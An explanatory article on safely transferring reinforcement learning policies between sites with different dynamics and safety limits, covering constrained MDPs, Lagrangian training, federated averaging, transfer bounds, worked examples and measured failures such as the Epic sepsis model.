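# Safe transfer of learned behaviour between AI systems deployed under different conditions and limits

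## One learned policy, several sites, different limits

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, observes the results, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more of a numerical reward. The resulting policy is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action in each situation. Training a policy takes a great deal of experience, including crashes and other failures, so engineers try not to start afresh for every machine. They train in one place, or in several at once, and run copies of the policy elsewhere. A site is any place, machine or organisation where a copy runs.

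Sites seldom have the same conditions and limits. One robot drives on dry concrete and another on wet tile, and one chemical reactor may be allowed to run hotter than another. A local limit is a safety constraint that holds at a particular site and may be looser, tighter or absent at others. Transfer is safe when the policy respects the local limits of its new site. Good performance there does not show that the transfer was safe, because a policy can still do the task well while breaking a limit it did not have before.

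### What sites share, and why

Sites usually share a policy because one site has too little data of its own. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, give the example of smart home devices. Households react differently to the same action, a single device rarely gathers enough data to train a reliable policy, and privacy often keeps the provider from collecting the images and sound that the devices record. Sites also share because practice at the destination can be prohibitively expensive. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars, which developers train in simulation first for this reason. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, lists joint training projects in driving, medical treatment and factory maintenance. Jin, Zhang and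 Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, consider devices that jointly fine-tune one language model while different groups of users supply different fairness constraints.

Several things can pass between sites. A new site may receive a finished policy and run it as it stands, which is zero-shot transfer if the site does no further training. Sites that learn together more often exchange parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, or gradients, the changes to those numbers that would improve results locally. *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) describes an earlier system in which workers needed fewer practice episodes because they pooled a weighted average of their gradients and drew on the parameters of a more mature model. Sites can also share value functions, which estimate how much reward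 will follow from a given situation. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) also lists datasets and world models, which are networks that predict the next state. A second network can learn from a policy's outputs, either recorded demonstrations or the probabilities that a teacher policy gives to each action.

The choice of which networks to share affects how much a receiving site learns about the limits behind the behaviour. In the 2024 paper by Jin and colleagues, sites exchange their policy networks and the networks that estimate future reward. Each site keeps its network for estimating future cost, because that network contains private information about the local constraint. An ordinary policy network therefore arrives with no record of the limit it was trained under.

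### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" signals that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The expected return of a policy π is

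J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the expectation E averages over chance in the starting state, the policy and the dynamics.

Developers could write safety into the reward as a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on that: with a penalty of 100 points for a collision, a policy may still steer into one if enough reward lies on the other side, or if the developer scaled the penalty badly. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two accounts apart. It adds a cost c(s, a) and a cost budget d, and the problem becomes

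maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, built exactly like J_r. In robotics the reward might encourage reaching a goal while the cost counts collisions. A CMDP can hold several costs, each with its own budget. The textbook's example is a network of drones, which has to avoid collisions, deliver messages in time, keep a reserve of battery and stay within its radio spectrum.

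J_c depends on both the policy and the site, because the expectation is taken over the site's dynamics. The same network therefore has one expected cost in a simulator and another on real hardware. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the gap between the two and stresses that the real cost can exceed d even when the simulated cost does not.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

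A limit on expected cost allows individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The model assigns a high cost to every step above that maximum and caps the expected total. Some runs may overheat, as long as the average total cost over many runs stays under the cap.

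*Saute RL* (2022), a study of methods that aim to keep every run within its limit, shows that an average can hide much higher costs in some runs. In a simulated driving task, a standard method that constrains average cost had a mean cost of 16.65 during training, but the 99th percentile was 64.07. The study's own method, Sauté, reduced the mean to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, with a slightly lower task score (2.81 against 2.91). Because the mean was still above zero, some runs must have had a cost. If at most one run in a hundred did, those runs had an average cost of at least 22.

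Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven common ways to write a safety limit. Some cap an expected value, and one caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost, either in total over the run or at each step, to stay within its threshold with probability 1. Policies that meet the strictest limits are safer but usually earn less reward.

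A limit on the total cost of every run can be rewritten as a limit at every step by tracking the remaining budget. Each step subtracts its cost from that budget and divides the remainder by the discount factor for the next step. The run stays within the limit if and only if no single cost exceeds the remaining budget. No tracking of this kind can turn a limit on the average cost across runs into a guarantee for each run. If two sites both set a limit of "at most 2", but one applies it to the mean and the other to every run, a policy that complies at the first can fail at the second without behaving any differently.

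### A price on cost

The most common way to train within a budget is to put a price on cost. The constrained problem turns into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two moves. First the algorithm improves the policy on this score at the current price, with any ordinary reinforcement learning method. Then it estimates the expected cost and adjusts the price:

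λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

with η a small step size. While the policy overspends, the price climbs and costly actions become less attractive. While it stays under budget, the price falls, to zero if need be.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a sufficiently general class of policies, the priced problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The right price may still not identify the right policy, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show with a small counterexample in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent patrols two regions from a base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the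 two available moves solves the problem exactly.

The agent can't learn that solution from fixed multipliers. If the two regions give equal rewards that are lower than the base's, the agent returns to base after every visit, which leaves only half its time for two regions that together need two thirds. If their rewards are equal but higher than the base's, it stays in one region for good. If all three rewards are equal, every policy scores the same, including those that don't meet the requirement. If the two regions' rewards differ, the agent neglects the region with the lower reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore propose to keep adjusting the multipliers while the policy is running.

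In practice, the basic update rule accumulates past violations, so the multiplier on violations tends to overshoot, and training swings between breaking the limit and excessive caution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from control engineering to damp these swings. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks to study how the multiplier behaves. The best multiplier varied with the task and, within a task, with the budget. On one navigation task with a budget of 25, all three methods they compared for setting the multiplier ended above the budget on average, at 25.48, 25.52 and 30.84. On another, tightening the budget reduced reward only slightly until the budget reached about 20,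 but reward fell sharply below that.

A multiplier therefore suits one site, because the right value depends on the dynamics, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, and on the budget, as Spoor and colleagues measured. Once training ends, the trade-off that the multiplier produced is fixed in the policy's parameters, and a copy of the policy makes the same trade-off at a site that needs a different multiplier.

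### Federated averaging

Sites that train a model together usually use federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed it at Google for mobile phones, which had slow connections and whose owners would rather not upload everything they type. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* uses the name "federated learning" for training in which sites send model updates and keep the raw data on site.

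The procedure is a loop. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of sites. Each site trains its copy for a while on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server then carries out the aggregation, the step that combines the returned copies into one model:

w ← Σ (n_k / n) w_k,

where w_k stands for the parameters from site k, n_k for the number of training examples there, and n for the total. The new model goes out and the next round begins. Because each site does a good deal of training between exchanges, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a version that exchanges a gradient after every step.

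McMahan and colleagues averaged two neural networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average did better on the full dataset than either network alone when both had started from the same random parameters, but it did badly when they had started from different ones. This is why every round of the loop begins from a common model. The loop also protects privacy only partially, because in a simple word-counting model the update can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

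The same loop works for policies. In the 2022 paper by Jin and colleagues, each site improves its own value function or policy several times, the server averages the results with equal weight, and each site keeps its own records of what happened there. The aim is a single policy with the highest mean return across all sites. This objective has no cost term, and the mean can be high even when one site does badly. The 2024 paper by Jin and colleagues adds the limits by giving each site its own Lagrangian.

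### How sites differ

Heterogeneity is the degree to which sites differ. In ordinary federated learning, sites differ mostly in their data. For example, one person may photograph dogs while another photographs food. *Beyond Easy Clients* explains that with policies, heterogeneity comes from the environments. It is natural to sort these differences by the parts of a CMDP.

The dynamics may differ between sites, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences. Wind, for example, changes how a drone responds to the same command. Jin and colleagues simulate such differences by changing the length of a pole that a cart has to balance.

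Sites may have different budgets or cost functions even when the physics is the same. Jin and colleagues tested this in the 2024 paper with simulated control tasks. In the pole-balancing task, each site penalised the cart for entering certain positions, and neither site could observe the other's penalty. A policy trained at only one site met that site's limit but broke the other's. It also earned the maximum reward, so the violation could not be detected from its score.

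Actions may differ between sites because the hardware differs. A robot's embodiment is its physical form, including its links, joints, reach and actuators. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a simulated two-legged runner whose thigh, shin and foot motors may have different torque ranges at two sites. In *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Differing Action Spaces via Q-Network Representations* (2022), the new site has an entirely different set of actions, and the old site's value estimates provide extra reward to guide learning at the new site. Embodiment and dynamics overlap, since a heavier arm is a different body and also responds differently to the same command.

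Sites may also have different goals. *FedGuide* (2026) simulates a reaching arm with four preferences (default, speed, stability and efficiency) while also varying the arm's mass, damping and motor gearing. Together, these differences pull the local policies towards incompatible solutions and make their average less reliable.

Research on federated policies has mostly measured differences in dynamics and goals. For instance, *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses one number for how far the sites' dynamics diverge and another for how far their rewards diverge. Both numbers would be zero for two sites that differ only in their safety budgets.

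### One cart, three sites

A small invented example shows why these differences need separate treatment. A delivery cart slips with probability 0.01 at each step at site A, whatever happened before, and carries on afterwards. Every slip adds a cost of 1 in the following step. The discount factor is 0.99. The first possible cost falls at step 1, so the expected total is

J_c = 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.01 × 99 = 0.99.

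Site A has a budget of 2, and the cart is comfortably within it. The same policy then goes to two other sites.

| Site | Slip probability per step | Expected cost | Budget | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2 | yes |
| B | 0.03 | 2.97 | 2 | no |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | no |

Site B has the same budget that the cart met at A, but its floor is smoother, so the cart slips three times as often and the cost rises to 2.97. At site C the floor and the rate of slipping are the same as at A, but the budget is smaller. If the multiplier starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, one update lowers it to 0.899 at A and raises it to 1.097 at B and 1.049 at C.

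The two failures call for different information. Site B's rulebook contains nothing new, so someone would have to measure the floor, or let the cart slip a few times, to learn that a budget of 2 allows a slip rate of only about 0.02 there. At site C, the problem is the budget rather than the floor. C's operators can state that budget in advance, so a developer could retrain the cart at A to slip half as often before it leaves.

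Averaging over sites can hide a failure at one of them. The mean expected cost over A and B is 1.98, just under 2, so a training procedure that checks only the average would accept the policy that fails at B. If any of the three sites prohibited slipping entirely, the cart would break that rule even at A, where it has a 63 per cent chance of slipping at least once in the first hundred steps.

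## Why a policy that is safe at one site can fail at another

The delivery cart slips with the same probability at every step, whatever happened before, but few real systems behave like that. A robot that drifts off course has a different view a moment later and chooses its next action from that view, so a policy's mistake changes the situations it has to handle afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that this dependence violates a common assumption of statistical learning, that all examples are independent draws from one distribution. The assumption can hold for an image classifier, which still gets its next photograph from the same collection after mislabelling one.

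### Compounding errors

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common problem, called compounding error, in robots that learn by imitating an expert. The training data cover only the situations the expert visited. A small error takes the robot slightly outside them, where the policy is less reliable, so the robot makes more errors and drifts further away. One standard remedy is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in every state the robot reached, and retrain on the answers. The new data cover the states the policy reaches at that site. At a site with different dynamics, the robot drifts differently and may reach states that neither set of data covers.

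An example with invented numbers shows how much the dynamics matter. A vehicle drives along a sloping path, and without steering its distance from the centre line would grow by 20 per cent per step. The policy's steering removes 30 per cent of the distance at the start of each step, leaving 90 per cent, and bumps add a millimetre per step. The vehicle settles about 10 mm from the line. On a wet path the policy follows the same steering rule, but the steering has a third of its effect and removes only 10 per cent. Each step now multiplies the distance by 1.1 before the bumps add their millimetre, and a vehicle that starts on the line is 1.16 metres from it after 50 steps.

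How fast errors grow also depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) compares policies that choose from a fixed list, such as words or chess moves, with policies that output continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. The total error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps when actions come from a fixed list, but it can grow exponentially when they are continuous, even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance fades quickly.

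Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Both systems are stable without any control input. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner whose demonstrations don't reveal which system it is in cannot both imitate the expert well and be sure of keeping the system stable. The theorem concerns imitation within one system, but the construction is just as relevant to transfer because it shows that a controller can be right for one site and destabilise another that would have been stable without it.

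The exponential result applies to simple policies, in which similar states lead to similar actions and any randomness is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that errors grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time, or when it generated actions with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an output in stages. They also prove that plain imitation works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. For unstable systems, they show that no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

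### A bound on the extra cost

As and colleagues derive their bound on the gap between simulated and real cost for any policy in a CMDP, whether it learned by imitation or from rewards. Call the training site A and the new site B. With a single training site, the bound is

J_c^B(π) ≤ J_c^A(π) + (γ L_C / (1 − γ)) × E_A[ W(s, a) ].

The first two quantities are the policy's expected discounted costs at B and at A, and γ is the discount factor. W(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the two sites' dynamics. It is the least work needed to turn the next-state probabilities at A into those at B, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. E_A averages this distance over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs at A, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

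L_C is the Lipschitz constant, or maximum slope, of V(s), the expected future cost at site B for a policy that starts in state s. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of states, of the difference in V to the distance between the states. If L_C is large, a small change in state at B can greatly increase the expected future cost.

The derivation takes two steps. First, imagine a run that follows A's dynamics for t steps and B's from then on. With t = 0 its expected cost is J_c^B, and as t grows the cost approaches J_c^A. Delaying the switch by one step replaces a single transition at B with one at A, and this changes the total only through the state in which the run arrives. Adding up the changes for all t gives an exact equation:

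J_c^B(π) − J_c^A(π) = (γ / (1 − γ)) × E_A[ E_B V(s′) − E_A V(s′) ].

Inside the brackets, E_B V(s′) and E_A V(s′) are the averages of V over the next state under each site's dynamics. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, because a difference can arise at every step. Second, V changes by at most L_C per unit of distance, so the two averages differ by at most L_C × W(s, a). Substituting this gives the bound. In the version by As and colleagues, both terms on the right are averages over many simulated variants, because they train in all of them.

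For the cart, take two states, "just slipped" and "not slipped", one unit apart. A slip costs 1 and has no effect on later steps, so L_C is 1. The slip probability is 0.01 at A and 0.03 at B, so W is 0.02. The bound comes to

0.99 + (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.02 = 0.99 + 1.98 = 2.97,

which is exactly the cost at B. It is exact because all of the shifted probability goes to the costlier state. Usually some of the difference between two sites is harmless, or even helpful, and then the bound overstates the cost. The factor of 99 explains why an increase of only about 0.01 in the slip probability uses up the cart's budget.

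Compounding enters the bound mainly through L_C. Suppose that a slip at B leaves the cart at an angle, so that it slips again at the next step with probability 0.5, while nothing changes at A. A slip then adds its own cost of 1 and raises the expected cost of later slips, so L_C rises to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.47), or about 1.87. The average distance rises to about 0.025, because the cart at A is in the state that follows a slip about 1 per cent of the time, and the two sites differ greatly in that state. The expected cost at B is 5.55 instead of 2.97, and the bound is again exact.

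According to As and colleagues, estimating L_C and W takes data from the real site, so in practice nobody can calculate the bound before deployment. The bound also assumes that both sites have the same cost function. It doesn't include the budget, so at site C, where only the budget differs, the second term is zero.

### Policies at the edge of the budget

A policy that is safe in a nearly perfect simulator can still be unsafe in reality, as a counterexample by As and colleagues shows. An agent in a starting state chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step for ever, or to a state that gives neither. In simulation, the first action leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and the second with probability ½, where ε is small. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget is just large enough for the first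 action in simulation, and training selects that action because it earns more reward. In reality, the first action exceeds the budget, however small ε is, and only the second would have been safe.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the budget is about 49.6 and the real cost is about 49.7, so the example shows only a small violation from a tiny mismatch. The mismatch still matters because an algorithm that maximises reward tends to use the whole budget, and a policy with no margin exceeds the budget as soon as the new site is slightly worse.

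Results on real hardware can be much worse than that. The policies that As and colleagues trained across randomised simulators met their limits in simulation but went far over them on a real remote-controlled race car and a real four-legged robot. For the robot, the limit applied to the number of steps in which any joint was in the outer part of its range.

### Averages across sites

The cart's mean cost over A and B is within the budget even though B is almost 50 per cent over it. With more sites, the mean can stay within the budget while one site exceeds it by far more. If there are 99 sites like A and one where the cart slips at every step, that one site's expected cost is 99, the highest possible, but the mean over all 100 sites is still only 1.97. A developer who checked each site's cost separately would find the failure.

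Training across randomised simulators has the same weakness, because the usual version limits only the average cost across the simulated variants. A policy can exceed the limit in some variants if it stays well below it in others, and the real site may resemble the variants where it fails.

### How many clean tests are enough

Testing avoids the need to know L_C or W, but it takes many episodes to rule out rare violations. If a policy breaks a limit in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that n independent episodes all pass is (1 − p)^n. This probability equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, so after n episodes without a violation, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular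 complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

To show that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation among them raises the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent. Robot experiments usually have far fewer episodes. On the four-legged robot, As and colleagues ran each policy ten times, and ten runs without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 26 per cent. The tester must also restart the count whenever the policy changes, which happens every round in federated training.

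Testers can't make up for having too few episodes at each site by pooling results across sites. If 100 sites each run 30 episodes without a violation, the 3,000 episodes put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the average violation rate, but the upper bound for any one site is still almost 10 per cent.

A policy that runs without violations at one site may still be unsafe at another. Suppose the dynamics at two sites are so similar that a step turns out differently only once in 10,000 times. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one difference is still about 9.5 per cent. If one difference is enough to cause a violation, a policy that completed 3,000 episodes without a violation at the first site could break the limit in almost a tenth of episodes at the second.

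### Measured failures

An early experiment on safe transfer failed badly in one of its four cases. In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) trained two simulated robots to travel down a hallway using a camera. The "Point" robot controlled its speed and heading directly, while the four-legged "Doggo" had to learn to walk. Both earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for touching an obstacle. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full 1,000-step episode. The obstacles were walls in training and either poles or simulated people at the new sites. The simulated people moved according to motion-capture recordings.

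| Robot and new obstacles | Cost after zero-shot transfer | Cost when trained there from scratch | Reward after transfer | Reward from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1000 | 0.4 | 756 | 1090 |
| Point, people | 5.5 | 16 | 935 | 1040 |
| Doggo, poles | 3.1 | 1.8 | 877 | 800 |
| Doggo, people | 3.9 | 2.2 | 946 | 965 |

The Point robot's cost among poles was a hundred times the limit. If each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, a robot would reach that total by touching a pole throughout the episode. Knight and Achiam mention that a robot that has never met a round obstacle can get stuck between poles. The Point robot still earned about 70 per cent of the reward of a robot trained among poles, so it would have been hard to tell from its reward how badly it had failed. The other three transfers stayed within the limit, including both with moving people, which the researchers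 had considered extremely difficult, so it would have been hard to guess in advance which case would fail.

Knight and Achiam found that transferred robots that kept training at the new site accumulated much less total cost than robots that started training there from scratch. They attribute this mostly to the similarity between the sites.

A well-documented case outside robotics is a hospital warning system. The system only makes predictions, but its alerts prompt doctors and nurses to act. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It trained the model on data from a few hospitals and supplied it to hundreds. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays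 at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis.

The usual measure for such a model is the probability that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

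Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers thought were too imprecise to be useful in care.

Later comparisons between hospitals are stronger evidence that the site matters. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the model and found an average score of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, with scores from 0.54 to 0.72. The model scored 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance, at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12 per cent of admissions), and 0.72 at the two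 with the least, so the average describes neither group well. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also performed worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. Because no site ran it without fine-tuning, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design.

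Even after fine-tuning, the sites needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. The alerts may also have affected the results, since they can lead doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders. Ross and colleagues had described the same kind of feedback in robots.

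In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated diabetes care to test policies that choose actions under an explicit safety constraint. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals. The researchers trained them with eight constrained learning algorithms, using one simulated patient for each combination of three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. They then tested the policies, with no further training, on nine other patients for each form of treatment. These patients differed in how strongly they responded to insulin and how fast they absorbed it, and the policies could not observe either property directly.

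The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. For example, with constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method that limits the size of each policy update, time in range fell from 87.3 to 76.7 per cent and the risk index rose from 4.09 to 5.72. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37 per cent of the time even on the training patients.

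This was a hard test because a policy trained on only one patient has no chance to learn how patients vary. The test runs also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, so some of the violations may come from errors that built up over the longer run rather than from the change of patient. The published figures are averages, so some of the new patients may have had a risk index considerably worse than 6.6.

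## Averaging policies from sites that behave differently

The insulin policies in the diabetes experiment might have worked better for new patients if they had been trained at many sites. Federated learning allows that, but the server then has to combine policies learned under different dynamics. In the simplest version of this problem, all sites have the same states, actions and rewards, none has its own constraint, and only the dynamics differ.

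### QAvg and PAvg

Jin and colleagues (2022) propose two algorithms for this case. QAvg is a federated form of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state-action pair. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each round of QAvg has three steps.

1. Local updates. Site k moves each entry of its table towards a fresh estimate, using its own dynamics P_k and a step size η:
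 Q_k(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q_k(s, a) + η [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P_k(s′ | s, a) max Q_k(s′, a′) ],
 where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The site repeats this E times.
2. Averaging. The server takes the plain mean of the n tables, entry by entry.
3. Redistribution. Every site overwrites its table with the mean and begins the next round.

After training, the policy chooses the action with the highest averaged value in each state.

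PAvg runs the same loop on a table of probabilities, π(a | s). Each site shifts the probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected return, and the server averages the results. A shift can leave numbers that are negative or don't sum to 1, so the ProjPAvg variant replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities. The SoftPAvg variant avoids this by computing the probabilities from unrestricted scores with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

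Tables work only for small problems. For larger ones, Jin and colleagues use neural networks and average their parameters, which only approximates averaging the functions the networks compute.

### An environment that belongs to no site

The central result of the paper is that QAvg converges to the best policy for an imaginary environment, whose dynamics are the average of the sites' dynamics:

P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1/n) Σ P_k(s′ | s, a).

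When the sites average after every update, they all begin each round with the same table. The term max Q(s′, a′) is therefore the same everywhere, and the updates differ only in P_k. Averaging the updates then averages the P_k, which gives an ordinary Q-learning update for the imaginary environment. With more local updates, the tables drift apart between rounds, but the error still goes to zero. If the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the error after t updates is at most 16γE / ((1 − γ)³ (t + E)).

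How well a policy does in the imaginary environment can differ from how well it does on average at the real sites. Jin and colleagues bound the difference for every policy π and starting state s:

| V̄(s) − V_I(s) | ≤ γ κ₁ / (1 − γ)².

V̄ is the policy's expected return averaged over the real sites, and V_I is its expected return in the imaginary environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. κ₁ measures heterogeneity. It is the largest sum, for any state and policy, of the absolute differences between each site's next-state probabilities and the averaged ones, taken over all next states and all sites. In a single step, the difference in probabilities can change the expected return by at most γκ₁/(1 − γ), because no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a difference can arise at every step, as in the bound by As and colleagues.

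The delivery cart shows how loose the bound by Jin and colleagues can be. Averaging sites A and B gives a slip probability of 0.02 and an expected cost of 1.98, which is exactly the mean of the two real costs, so the true difference is zero. With κ₁ at 0.04, the bound is 0.99 × 0.04 / 0.01² = 396, about four times the highest cost the cart could incur. The bound by As and colleagues was exact for the same cart because it used the actual effect of a slip on future cost, which is 1, whereas the bound by Jin and colleagues assumes the worst case of 100. Their bound does establish that the difference vanishes as the sites become alike, but it concerns only the mean across sites.

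### Two doors

Zhu and Gong (2025), in *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments*, object that the averaged environment may not match any real site. Moving through it is like drawing a new site at random before every step, whereas a real robot stays at one site. They propose drawing the site once and keeping it for the whole run. Their algorithm shares both the policy and the value estimates, and its remaining error is proportional to how much the sites differ.

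In an invented example of what goes wrong, a robot stands in a room with two doors. Only the left door opens at site 1, and only the right door opens at site 2. Once outside, the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the averaged environment, each door opens with probability ½ at every attempt.

| Policy | Return at site 1 | Return at site 2 | Mean of the sites | Averaged environment |
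|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try left | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.18 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Try left, then right | 9 | 8.1 | 8.55 | 8.18 |

All three policies do equally well in the averaged environment. QAvg would give both doors the same value and settle on one of them, so the robot would never get out at one of the two sites. The example also contradicts a claim by Jin and colleagues that a policy's mean return over the real sites is never lower than its return in the averaged environment. Here the mean return is 4.5, and the return in the averaged environment is 8.18. Their convergence result and their bound don't depend on that claim.

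A single MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in a given state. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves that this doesn't hold for a policy shared by sites with different dynamics. In some problems with only two sites, the best random policy beats every deterministic one, and a policy that uses the history beats every policy that uses only the present state. The doors example is one of these problems. The view of the room doesn't reveal the site, so choosing a door by coin toss is a hedge, but a failed attempt at the left door does reveal it, and a policy with memory can use that information. Different rewards alone don't have this effect, because if the sites have the same dynamics, the shared problem reduces to a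 single site with the averaged reward.

Hedging is less attractive where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose the wrong door led to a staircase instead of being locked. The coin-tossing robot would fall in half of its runs at each site. The robot that always goes left would never fall at site 1 and always fall at site 2. Unless the robot stays in the room, no shared policy can bring the average fall rate across the two sites below one half, because the robot must choose a door before it has any evidence of which site it is at.

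### The best shared policy depends on where episodes start

Jin and colleagues show that when sites share a policy, the best action in a state can depend on how the system got there, which isn't the case at a single site. Their counterexample has a rich state with large rewards and a poor state with none. In the poor state, one action has no penalty and the other has a small one. The penalised action leads back to the rich state at site 2, but at site 1 no action does.

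If every episode starts in the rich state, only the system at site 1 ever reaches the poor state. Accepting the penalty at site 1 is pointless, so the best shared policy never does. If episodes start in the poor state, the systems at both sites are in it, and accepting the penalty is worthwhile because of the possible gain at site 2. The starting state therefore determines how strongly being in the poor state indicates which site a system is at. Jin and colleagues show that the result still holds when they add small probabilities of moving between the states, so that each can be reached from the other.

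The averaged environment is an ordinary MDP, so it has a policy that is best from every starting point. The best shared policy for the actual sites can depend on the starting point, so QAvg can't always find it. For example, two warehouse fleets with identical floors might need different shared policies if they start from different loading bays.

### How much return averaging loses

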